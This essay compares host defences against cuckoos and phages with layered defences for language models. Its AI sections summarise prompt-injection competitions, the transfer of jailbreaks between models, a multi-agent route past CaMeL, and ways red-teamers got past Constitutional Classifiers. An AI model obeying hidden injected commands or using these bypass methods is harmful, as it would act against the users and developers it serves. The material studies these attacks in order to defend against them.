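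The drongos made few mistakes given how strictly they rejected eggs. In four trials they threw out one of their own eggs instead of the foreign one, and in two they threw out both. If one of these cuckoos lays 20 eggs a year, drongos will accept about 1.3 of them. Only a fifth of nests survive predators and accidents, so she will produce about one surviving chick every four years. Lund and colleagues estimate that a common cuckoo laying as many eggs would produce more than five a year.

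### Bacteria with different immune memories

Variety has a further benefit against a parasite that evolves quickly, and biologists have tested this directly in bacteria. Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR. It stores short pieces of viral DNA, known as spacers, in the bacterium's genome and uses them to recognise and destroy the same virus later. The bacterium's descendants inherit its spacers. Each spacer matches one short stretch of the virus's DNA, so a single mutation in that stretch can let the virus escape.

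van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, isolated 48 immune clones of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They grew each clone separately and in equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48, using every clone equally often at each level of variety. Each population shared its flask with bacteria that resist the virus in another way, through an altered surface, and the researchers added a billion virus particles.

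Virus levels stayed high in 44 of the 48 single-clone populations, whereas the virus quickly died out in all six flasks with the full mixture. Every clone was immune at the start, but in 43 of the single-clone populations a virus that could overcome the clone's immunity evolved within two days. No such virus appeared in mixtures of 24 or 48 clones. With the virus present, the CRISPR bacteria also did 11 times better against their competitors in the full mixture than on average as single clones.

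Invented numbers show why. Suppose one virus in 10 million has the mutation that defeats a particular spacer. Among 100 million viruses, about ten will have it, and in a single-clone population they can infect every CRISPR bacterium they meet. In an even mixture of n clones, such a mutant can infect only one in n, and the others destroy it. If a successful infection releases 30 new viruses, each mutant leaves on average

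30 / n successors.

In a mixture of six bacterial clones, each infection by the mutant virus causes an average of 5 more, so the mutant spreads. In a mixture of 48, each causes about 0.6 more, so the mutant's line dies out. A virus needs both mutations to defeat two spacers, and only one in 100 trillion would have both.

Making one clone stronger makes a successful mutant less likely to appear, but if one does, every member of a uniform population is vulnerable to it. In a mixture, a mutant that defeats one clone gains little. The virus never overcame five of the clones in the experiment, three of which had several spacers, so a mixture might have done well only because it contained one of these five. The researchers therefore compared each mixture with its best member grown alone, and the mixtures still had a growth advantage of about 50 per cent.

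*Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* uses simulations to reproduce the protective effect of variety. Another modelling paper, *CRISPR-Induced Distributed Immunity in Microbial Populations*, points out that two populations can look equally immune even though only one has this variety. Testing each bacterium against the current virus would miss the difference, which matters only once the virus starts to change.

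Variety protects only against attacks on the part that varies. When van Houte and colleagues gave the virus a gene that disables CRISPR, the virus persisted no matter how many clones there were, because all the clones depended on CRISPR. The protection may also be temporary. *CRISPR-Cas in Pseudomonas aeruginosa provides transient population-level immunity against high phage exposures* reports that in populations given a high dose of virus, bacteria with CRISPR immunity predominated for a while, but bacteria with altered surfaces then replaced them.

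### Attacks that work on several language models

Millions of people use identical copies of the same language model, and these copies are like a population of bacteria that all carry the same spacer. Different companies using different models could still provide variety, but only if an attack developed on one model seldom works on another.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

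The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

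*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) shows the same asymmetry. Injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who wants to reach many models should therefore practise on the strongest one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier competition, also found high transfer rates and warns that different AI systems may fail together.

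Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for the cause in 20 open models. They gave each model 10,000 harmless requests and linked each request to the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models was then

links that both models have / links that at least one of them has.

They also tested every model on 10,329 jailbreak attempts. Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, no highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but jailbreaks also sometimes transferred well between dissimilar models.

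To test whether similarity causes transfer, they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked better on the original. The same happened in the other two pairs. An attacker could therefore build a practice target by sending the real model only harmless requests. Developers who train new models on the answers of existing ones presumably also make their models more alike.

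Given these results, companies' use of different models probably does little to protect users. In the mixed bacterial populations, a mutation that defeated one spacer was useless against the others. Attacks that beat a strong language model often beat the rest, so they are more like the gene that disables CRISPR than like such a mutation. An attacker also loses less from a failed attempt than a virus does. A virus that enters the wrong bacterium is destroyed, but a web page with a hidden command is still there for the next agent to read.

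### Marks that an attacker cannot write

Developers can also make a genuine instruction hard to copy by giving it a mark that attackers can't produce. The reserved tokens that open each role tag work this way, since nobody can type them. Unlike an egg signature, which works only while the parasite can't match it, a reserved token can be public and the same in every copy of a model, as long as the application controls who can insert it.

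A tag appears only at the start of a message, so other designs, such as the position gap that Wang and colleagues tested, mark every token. A developer could also change how the model represents the text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and the application could use one list for a word in an instruction and another for the same word in a web page. An attacker who wrote the page's text would have no control over which list the application used.

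None of this helps unless the model relies on the mark. Suppose a model obeys a text whenever this score is positive:

score = a × tag + b × style

Suppose a model scores text as a times its tag plus b times its style, and obeys a command if the score is positive. The tag counts as +1 for a user and −1 for a tool, and the style as +1 if the text sounds like a user and −1 if it sounds like a document. In ordinary training the two agree, so the score is always a + b or −(a + b), and a model with a = 4 and b = 0 behaves exactly like one with a = 1 and b = 3. But a user-style command in a web page has a tool tag, so it scores b − a. That is −4 in the first model, which ignores the command, and +2 in the second, which obeys it. If attackers can exaggerate the style, as they can with forged reasoning, even a model with a = 3 and b = 1 will obey once the style counts for more than +3.

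Dunnocks have the same problem, because they accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own. Edelman and colleagues fooled language models with imitation tags even though the real tags were still in place.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of mark against adaptive attacks, which are tuned to the particular defence they face. A language model revised each injection over six rounds, told only how often earlier versions had worked. One defence, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, but leaves the model to decide what to do. Another, ROPE, uses software to track where each value came from and block sensitive actions whose details can't be traced to the user. The table shows results for two older models on a set of open-ended tasks.

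| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed without an attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash: attacks that succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 46.7% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Spotlighting | 55.7% | 36.7% | 52.3% | 38.3% |
| ROPE | 2.9% | 43.3% | 0.7% | 25.0% |

Spotlighting made almost no difference to the attacks, while ROPE stopped nearly all of them. Some of the researchers who ran this test also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. Still, such a large difference suggests that a mark protects much better when ordinary software enforces it than when it depends on a model noticing it.

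### Untrusted text that cannot choose actions

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes enforcement further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the process works like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out the actions for the task.
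2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a second model extracts it. This quarantined model can't give the planner instructions.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy and allows or blocks the action.

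Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes, and the notes contain a hidden command to send out passwords. The command may completely fool the quarantined model, but the program has no step for sending passwords, so it can't send them. An attacker could still try to corrupt a value the program uses, such as the address for the summary. The labels and the policy are meant to catch this. CaMeL can't guarantee that the summary is accurate, and untrusted text can still determine which planned branch the program takes.

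In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when every agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. But Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences against adaptive attacks.

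The protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Most tasks failed because the planner must commit to a program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner foresaw the need. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of five models. It also takes more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

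The few attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL exploited a point where text lost its "untrusted" label. In one demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues had a coordinating agent collect job applicants' details from a database and ask a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. A command hidden in the database never reached the coordinator's planner, but the coordinator's program pasted it into the message to the second agent along with the summary. The second agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Both agents had followed CaMeL's rules, but text that the first had labelled as untrusted reached the second as an instruction.

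To solve this, the researchers send instructions and data between agents separately, and have the interpreter block any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of 4,745 attempted attacks succeeded. The share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. The labels can still be wrong. For example, suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the interpreter may label the "no" as trusted, even though it depends on the email's contents.

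Some tasks also require an agent to take instructions from untrusted text. A user may ask an agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page, and a planner that can't read the page can't know which actions to include. Ma and colleagues found such requests were the most dangerous. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and 43.3 per cent when the user specified everything. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, reports that most can't support tasks that depend on what the agent finds while doing them. For the to-do list, the user would have to approve the actions or accept the risk that someone else wrote some of them.

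## Defences in several layers

A host that overlooks a cuckoo's egg may get another chance to defend itself when the egg hatches, and a host that drives the cuckoo away before it lays never has to judge the egg. *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites* (Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore, 2014) describes defences at every stage of breeding, from before the parasite lays until its chick has left the nest. AI developers also place several safeguards between an attacker and a harmful answer. How much an extra layer helps depends on how many attacks get past the earlier layers and whether it misses the same ones.

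### A host's lines of defence

Hosts can first try to stop the parasite from laying. Many attack adult parasites, and great reed warblers can even kill cuckoos, according to *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*. Other hosts block the nest by sitting on it. Feeney and colleagues report that hosts in large colonies or cooperative groups suffer less parasitism. An attack can help even if the parasite still lays. In one study, mockingbirds mobbed shiny cowbirds on about 80 per cent of laying visits. The cowbirds endured the attacks until they had laid, but mobbing reduced the damage the cowbirds did to the host's clutch.

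The common cuckoo looks like a sparrowhawk, which hunts small birds, so hosts are less likely to mob it. Some hosts learn to tell the two apart, partly by watching their neighbours, and cuckoos of a rarer colour type then attract less mobbing. *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention* points out that defending a nest can also backfire, because alarm calls nearby may reveal the nest's position to a listening cuckoo.

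Egg rejection, the next line of defence, requires a host to see its eggs clearly. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* (Holleley, Grieve and colleagues, 2022) reports that Australian hosts with cup-shaped nests are generally good at ejecting cuckoo eggs, while those with domed nests mostly accept them. A domed nest is dark inside, and some cuckoos lay dark eggs that are hard to see there. Exceptions include the fairy-wren in *First recorded evidence of ejection of a cuckoo egg*.

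Once a parasitic chick has hatched, host parents can desert it, feed it less, peck it or remove it from the nest. If they fail to stop the parasite, they can still limit the damage, mainly by breeding again in the same season. A host that lays several small clutches instead of a few large ones risks fewer eggs in each nest, and biologists have suggested that parasitism favours this pattern in superb fairy-wrens.

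One line of defence can strengthen the next. Reed warblers reject more eggs after seeing a cuckoo, so spotting one can help them even if they fail to keep it out of the nest.

### Learning from the wrong chick

Reed warblers that reject foreign eggs still feed cuckoo chicks, which look very different from their own. *Ejecting chick cheats* (Grim, 2011) reviews an influential explanation that the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed in 1993. Lotem assumed that parents learn what their young look like from their first brood. A cuckoo chick soon has the nest to itself, so parents with a cuckoo in their first nest would learn to treat cuckoos as their own young and would reject their real young for the rest of their lives.

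A simplified version of the argument shows how much harm this does. Let p be the share of nests with a cuckoo chick, V the value of a normal brood, and S what a pair saves by rejecting a cuckoo chick. With probability 1 − p, a pair learns from its own young, and it then saves S in each later nest that has a cuckoo chick. With probability p, it learns from a cuckoo, and it then loses V in each later nest that doesn't have one. Compared with a pair that accepts every chick, its average gain per later nest is

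(1 − p) × p × S − p × (1 − p) × V = p × (1 − p) × (S − V)

Learning therefore benefits hosts only if S is greater than V, however common cuckoos are. But a cuckoo chick has usually destroyed the brood before its hosts could recognise it. Rejecting it then saves only the time and effort for another breeding attempt, which is rarely worth more than a whole brood.

Learning to recognise eggs is much safer than learning to recognise chicks. A first clutch with a cuckoo's egg usually contains the host's own eggs too, so the host learns to accept both kinds. It may accept similar cuckoo eggs later, but it won't throw out its own. Lotem's model can also explain why most of the cases of chick rejection known at the time were in hosts whose young grow up alongside the parasite.

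Grim objects to the assumption that hosts have to learn. In many species, birds breeding for the first time already reject foreign eggs, and studies have typically found that a female's age doesn't affect whether she recognises them. If recognition is inborn, parents can't mistakenly learn to recognise a parasite's chick as their own. Most of this evidence concerns eggs, but the limited data on chicks also count against Lotem's explanation.

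Some hosts do reject chicks. In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner found that superb fairy-wrens never abandoned their own broods. They abandoned 40 per cent of nests with a lone chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which specialises on them, and all nests with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses them only occasionally. Leaving any nest with a single chick could rid fairy-wrens of some cuckoos without their recognising them, but it can't explain the difference between the two species, because both were alone in the nest. Langmore and colleagues suggest that rejection has favoured bronze-cuckoo chicks that resemble the host's, and we would expect the specialist's chicks to resemble them more closely.

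Fairy-wrens have already lost their brood by the time they desert. *Evicting cuckoo nestlings from the nest* (Sato, Tokue and colleagues, 2010) reported that the large-billed gerygone, a small Australian songbird, can save its brood by picking up living chicks of the little bronze-cuckoo in its beak and throwing them out of the nest. In a second study that Grim describes, gerygones did this almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched and made no mistakes. Sato and colleagues did record mistakes, and both samples were small. When parents act this early, S is close to V, so the risk of learning the wrong chick matters much less. The cuckoos in these nests also hatched shortly after the host's chicks, so the parents may have had their own young to learn from.

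It is odd that gerygones wait for the cuckoo's egg to hatch, because rejecting the egg would remove the danger sooner. Sato, Mikami and Ueda (2010) propose that the cuckoo's egg lowers the risk to the host's own eggs. If a cuckoo removes one egg at random from a nest with two gerygone eggs, it is certain to take one of them, but if an earlier cuckoo's egg is also there, the chance falls to two in three. Keeping the egg helps only if cuckoos often visit the same nest more than once and the host can still remove the chick in time.

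Chick rejection may be more common than published studies suggest. Grim points out that hosts may recognise foreign chicks by ultraviolet colours, sounds or smells that people overlook, and may respond by bringing them less food. Researchers who stopped watching before the chick left the nest would also have missed any later rejection. Attisano (2026) summarises studies of a cuckoo and its host in New Caledonia, where the arms race involves chicks of several visual types.

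### How one defence blocks another

Chick rejection may also be rare because egg rejection leaves too few cuckoo chicks to reject. Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, describes a model, developed with Planqué and Franks, in which one defence prevents another from evolving. They call this strategy-blocking. The model compares types of host by their fitness, which is

w = 1 − ν + R × θ × f + R × φ × (1 − g) × (1 − f)

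The term 1 − ν is the host's yearly chance of survival, and f is the share of nests that escape parasitism. R is the number of young that a host without the defence produces in an unparasitised nest. A host with the defence produces a fraction θ of that, because it sometimes rejects its own young. In a parasitised nest, the defence fails with probability g, and when it works, the host produces a fraction φ of the normal number. The type with the highest w spreads. Like a strict acceptance threshold, a defence with θ below 1 can be worthwhile only if parasites are common enough.

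Earlier layers of defence change the value of a later one. Suppose, as an invented example, that cuckoos try to parasitise 20 of every 100 nests.

| Line of defence | Share of remaining cuckoos stopped | Nests still at risk, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Attacking adult cuckoos | 25% | 15 |
| Rejecting eggs | 80% | 3 |
| Rejecting chicks | 80% | 0.6 |

Rejecting chicks stops the same share of the cuckoos that reach it as rejecting eggs does, but after egg rejection that is only 2.4 nests in 100 instead of 12. Suppose a pair that rejects a cuckoo chick then raises one chick of its own in a second nest, and that pairs wrongly abandon their own brood of four in 2 per cent of nests without a cuckoo. Each wrong abandonment is a net loss of three chicks. Rejecting chicks would then gain hosts 12 young per 100 nests and lose them 5.1 if they did not reject eggs, compared with a gain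 of 2.4 and a loss of 5.8 if they do. Chick rejection would therefore spread in hosts that don't reject eggs, but it can't spread once egg rejection is established.

With Britton's figures for reed warblers, the host population consists of birds that accept everything, birds that reject eggs, or a mixture of the two. A richer environment supports more warblers and more cuckoos, but never enough cuckoo chicks to make chick rejection worthwhile. With the figures for superb fairy-wrens, chick rejection blocks egg rejection instead. Fairy-wrens are much more likely to raise another brood in the same season, because the Australian breeding season is longer and their eggs hatch sooner. They therefore gain more from deserting a cuckoo and lose less from deserting their own brood by mistake.

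In the model, a host can have both defences. Britton expected this where hosts reproduce quickly relative to their death rate and the environment is rich, but knew of no host that had both.

Grim reports that known chick rejecters fit the theory, because they generally fail to reject real cuckoo eggs. Gerygones can reportedly throw out badly matched experimental eggs, but the cuckoo's dark egg is hard to see in their domed nests. So egg rejection keeps chick rejection from evolving only while egg rejection works. If cuckoos evolve eggs that get past it, more of their chicks hatch, and rejecting chicks becomes worthwhile again.

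Blocking may also occur within a single line of defence. Egg signatures depend on both variety between females and uniformity within each clutch, and if these two features blocked each other, hosts that were strong in one would tend to be weak in the other. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* tested this in African warblers and weavers and found that hosts had raised one feature or the other.

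### Parasites that punish rejection

A host that rejects an egg may also provoke the parasite. Brown-headed cowbird chicks share the nest with the host's young, so a host that accepts a cowbird's egg can often still raise some of its own. According to the mafia hypothesis, cowbirds return to check on their eggs and destroy the clutches of hosts that removed them. Accepting the egg could then be the better choice.

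*Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance* (Hoover and Robinson, 2007) tested this on prothonotary warblers in Illinois. These warblers accept cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed the eggs themselves. They mounted the nest boxes on greased poles to keep other predators away, and shut cowbirds out of some boxes.

| Treatment | Nests | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
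| No cowbird egg, cowbirds had access | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left in place, cowbirds had access | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds shut out throughout | 16 | 0% |

Where cowbirds could return, nests without a cowbird egg produced 60 per cent fewer warblers than nests that kept one. The cowbirds seem to have benefited, because 85 per cent of the 20 warblers that lost a nest and laid again received another cowbird egg, compared with 36 per cent of other nests in the same period. Cowbirds also seem to have destroyed some nests that they had never parasitised. This may be "farming", in which a cowbird destroys a nest so that the host starts again and the cowbird gets another chance to lay.

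The researchers inferred that cowbirds were responsible, but the inference is strong because the closed boxes were all safe. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. Nest boxes may be unusually easy for cowbirds to find and watch. The experiment also followed only one nest per pair, so it did not measure how many young each pair raised over the season.

*Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) found the opposite pattern in dark-eyed juncos in Virginia. Researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. The nests with the eggs removed were more successful, and did about as well as nests that cowbirds had never parasitised. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept the egg produced any juncos, so a junco had little to gain by accepting it.

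These records did not come from an experiment designed to test retaliation. Cowbirds had reached the site only in the 1960s, and juncos there do not reject foreign eggs, so there may have been little time or reason for retaliation to evolve. Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may occur only in some places or in a few females. The two studies are therefore compatible, but retaliation can't be the general reason cowbird hosts accept foreign eggs unless it is much more widespread than the junco records suggest.

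*Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* presents a model in which retaliation benefits parasites when hosts adjust their behaviour. Destroying a clutch does not bring the parasite's egg back, but a host that has suffered retaliation may accept the parasite's next egg. In the simulations in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, retaliation evolves when many hosts reject eggs.

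Where parasites retaliate, a host that rejects their eggs may lose its own clutch, which reduces the benefit of rejection. The host can avoid this loss if it can also keep the parasite away, as the closed boxes did. Two defences can therefore be worth more together than separately, which is the reverse of strategy-blocking.

### Classifiers around a language model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. Their system at Anthropic adds two classifiers to a model that already has safety training. One screens the request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. Developers write a "constitution" of rules about what to allow and block, and language models use it to generate examples for training the classifiers.

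Outside testers, offered rewards of up to $15,000, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype that guarded against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of them found a jailbreak that made it answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product.

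A later version, which covered chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model did without classifiers. It added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests with new kinds of attack, it blocked 95 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. The results of the 3,000 hours of human testing do not apply to this version, because the testers attacked the much stricter prototype.

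Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the testers' attacks. The attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent with safety training. The rate fell to 2 per cent with the request classifier, and to 0.5 per cent with the answer classifier as well. The first figure is low, probably because testers had reworded many questions until they no longer asked for quite the same thing.

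Many of the best-scoring attacks exploited the grading instead of the classifiers. The grader gave points for expected content, so testers could raise their scores by getting the model to write very long answers. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the surrounding software had a fault and kept sending text after the answer classifier had flagged it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in the two-classifier defence, in which one classifier saw only the request and the other saw only the answer. Some attackers got past the first classifier by scattering a request through harmless material. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that the second classifier could not interpret it without seeing the request. The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, but it used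 50% more computing than the older pair.

They then reduced the computation needed by screening in two stages. In the final version, a linear probe reads the protected model's activations and checks all traffic. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of their scores. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

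| System | Serious failures in human testing | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a separate classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

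The new design clearly saves a lot of computing, but it is less clear how much it reduces refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare its final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. However, their own implementation of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the difference can't come from the new design.

The improvement in protection is also uncertain, because the numbers of failures are small. If the last system had the same true failure rate as the one before it, testers would still find at most one failure in 198,000 attempts about half the time. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the paid programme found some for the system in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools.

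### Independent and shared failures

Tests have generally found that several safeguards together stop many more attacks than one alone, but that skilled and persistent attackers can still get through.

Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and any one of them can block a request. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

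If three layers all miss the same 10 per cent of attacks, the second and third add nothing and that 10 per cent gets through. A developer who tested each layer separately would get the same results whether or not the layers missed the same attacks, so the layers have to be tested together.

Even a small overlap matters. Suppose all three layers miss the same 1 per cent of attacks and fail independently on the rest. To miss 10 per cent in total, each layer must miss about 9.1 per cent of the rest. The share that gets through is then

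0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 per cent.

This rate is about 11 times what it would be if the layers were completely independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared blind spot. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would hardly help. An attacker who finds the blind spot can aim every later attempt at it, and will then succeed far more often than 1.1 per cent of the time.

Layers are less likely to share a blind spot if they use different evidence. Even if a cuckoo's egg perfectly matches a warbler's, the warbler can still recognise the adult cuckoo. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads the model's activations, while their separate classifiers read only the text. When they compared how these ranked attack attempts, the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining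 two classifiers, and used less compute.

However, the researchers trained the probe on the judgements of another classifier, using examples from the same source. If those examples lack some kind of attack, both layers may miss it. They also chose the weights for the two scores using the same attacks on which they measured success. This may exaggerate the benefit, although equal weights did nearly as well.

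Two-stage screening has a further limitation, because the second stage sees only what the first passes on. If the first stage misses 1 per cent of attacks and the second misses 10 per cent of those it receives, the system misses

1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109, or 10.9 per cent.

That is slightly more than the second stage would miss if it saw every request, but the two-stage design uses less computing and produces fewer false positives. If the first stage flags 10 per cent of harmless requests and the second blocks 1 per cent of those, the system blocks only 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. By contrast, if any of three independent layers could block a request on its own, and each blocked 1 per cent of harmless requests, together they would block about 3 per cent. With two stages, developers can therefore give the first a strict acceptance threshold, so that it misses very little, and leave the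 second to clear most of the harmless requests that the first flags.

Such screening also makes a later defence easier to justify when few attacks reach it, because the later defence has fewer chances to make mistakes. A second-stage classifier that sees 5.5 per cent of traffic can make mistakes only there. A host that checks every brood can make a mistake at every nest, even when egg rejection has left few cuckoo chicks to find, and this is how egg rejection keeps chick rejection from evolving.

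## Whether the contest settles down

A success rate applies only to the defence tested and the current generation of attackers. Parasites evolve and human attackers learn, so the same defence may do worse next year, though the defenders may also have changed by then. Biologists distinguish several ways such a contest can go.

In escalation, or arms-race dynamics, both sides keep improving. Later parasites can exploit more kinds of host than earlier ones could, and later hosts can resist more kinds of parasite. In fluctuating selection, the favoured types keep changing and neither side improves overall. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which gives rarer types an advantage. When one of these rarer types becomes common, the parasites adapt to it and, in doing so, may lose the ability to exploit the earlier type.

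The contest may instead end with one side winning outright, or reach an equilibrium in which hosts tolerate some exploitation because a stronger defence would do them more harm than good. Reed warblers that seldom meet cuckoos, for example, would lose more than they gained by rejecting eggs. Hosts may also accept parasites because a defence that would benefit them has not yet evolved (lag).

### Testing opponents from different times

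Researchers can use a time-shift test to distinguish escalation from fluctuating selection. They collect both sides at several dates and test each against the other's past, present and future forms. According to *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum*, a steady rise in infection or resistance from past to future indicates escalation, while peaks and dips indicate fluctuation. The table shows how well attackers from three periods should do against defenders from the middle one.

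| Course of the contest | Attackers from the past | Attackers from the same time | Attackers from the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Worst | In between | Best |
| Fluctuating selection | Worse | Best, or close to it | Worse |
| Equilibrium or lag | No difference | No difference | No difference |

Escalation is also visible within a single population. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes a nested pattern, in which each type can do everything the previous type could, and more.

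A time-shift test needs more than two dates. If the favoured types cycle every 20 days, researchers who compare only day 0 with day 5 may see the attackers' success rise and mistake part of a cycle for escalation. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* therefore recommends testing against opponents from several past dates.

The test can't separate equilibrium from lag, because in both cases nothing changes. For that, researchers have to find out whether a host that defended itself would raise more young. If it would, they can also estimate how long the defence should take to spread. Suppose that birds breed once and raise four young in a normal nest, none if they accept a cuckoo's egg, and two if they reject it. They never reject their own eggs by mistake. If cuckoos parasitise a share p of nests, the ratio of rejecters to accepters grows in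 each generation by a factor of

(4 × (1 − p) + 2 × p) / (4 × (1 − p)) = 1 + p / (2 × (1 − p))

If one host bird in 1,000 rejects cuckoo eggs at first, rejecters become the majority after about 59 generations when cuckoos parasitise 20 per cent of nests, and after about 266 when they parasitise 5 per cent. A host species that cuckoos started using 50 years ago could easily still accept most of their eggs.

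Estimates for real birds are similar. *Defense behavior of two closely related but geographically distant host species* (Trnka, Ma and colleagues, 2023) cites work suggesting that egg rejection takes at least 30 to 100 years to evolve, and that it evolves faster where parasitism is common and very harmful. Recognition of adult cuckoos can spread much faster, because birds can learn it from one another.

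Trnka and colleagues also compared two related hosts to see whether they were at different stages of the contest. Great reed warblers in Slovakia rejected a blue model egg at 93 per cent of nests and physically attacked a model cuckoo at 71 per cent. For Oriental reed warblers in China, the figures were 66 and 37 per cent. The Chinese birds might be lagging, or they may have had less need of a defence, since cuckoos parasitised 36 per cent of nests at the Slovak site that year, compared with 20 and 31 per cent at the two Chinese sites. Comparing the two hosts at one point in time can't show which explanation is right.

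### Viruses, water fleas and egg colours

Contests between bacteria and the viruses that infect them are the easiest to follow because both go through many generations in a few weeks. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that most early laboratory contests lasted only half a cycle to one and a half cycles. In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and then the virus evolves to overcome it. The contests stopped when the bacteria changed the surface molecules that the virus attaches to in a way that the virus could not match.

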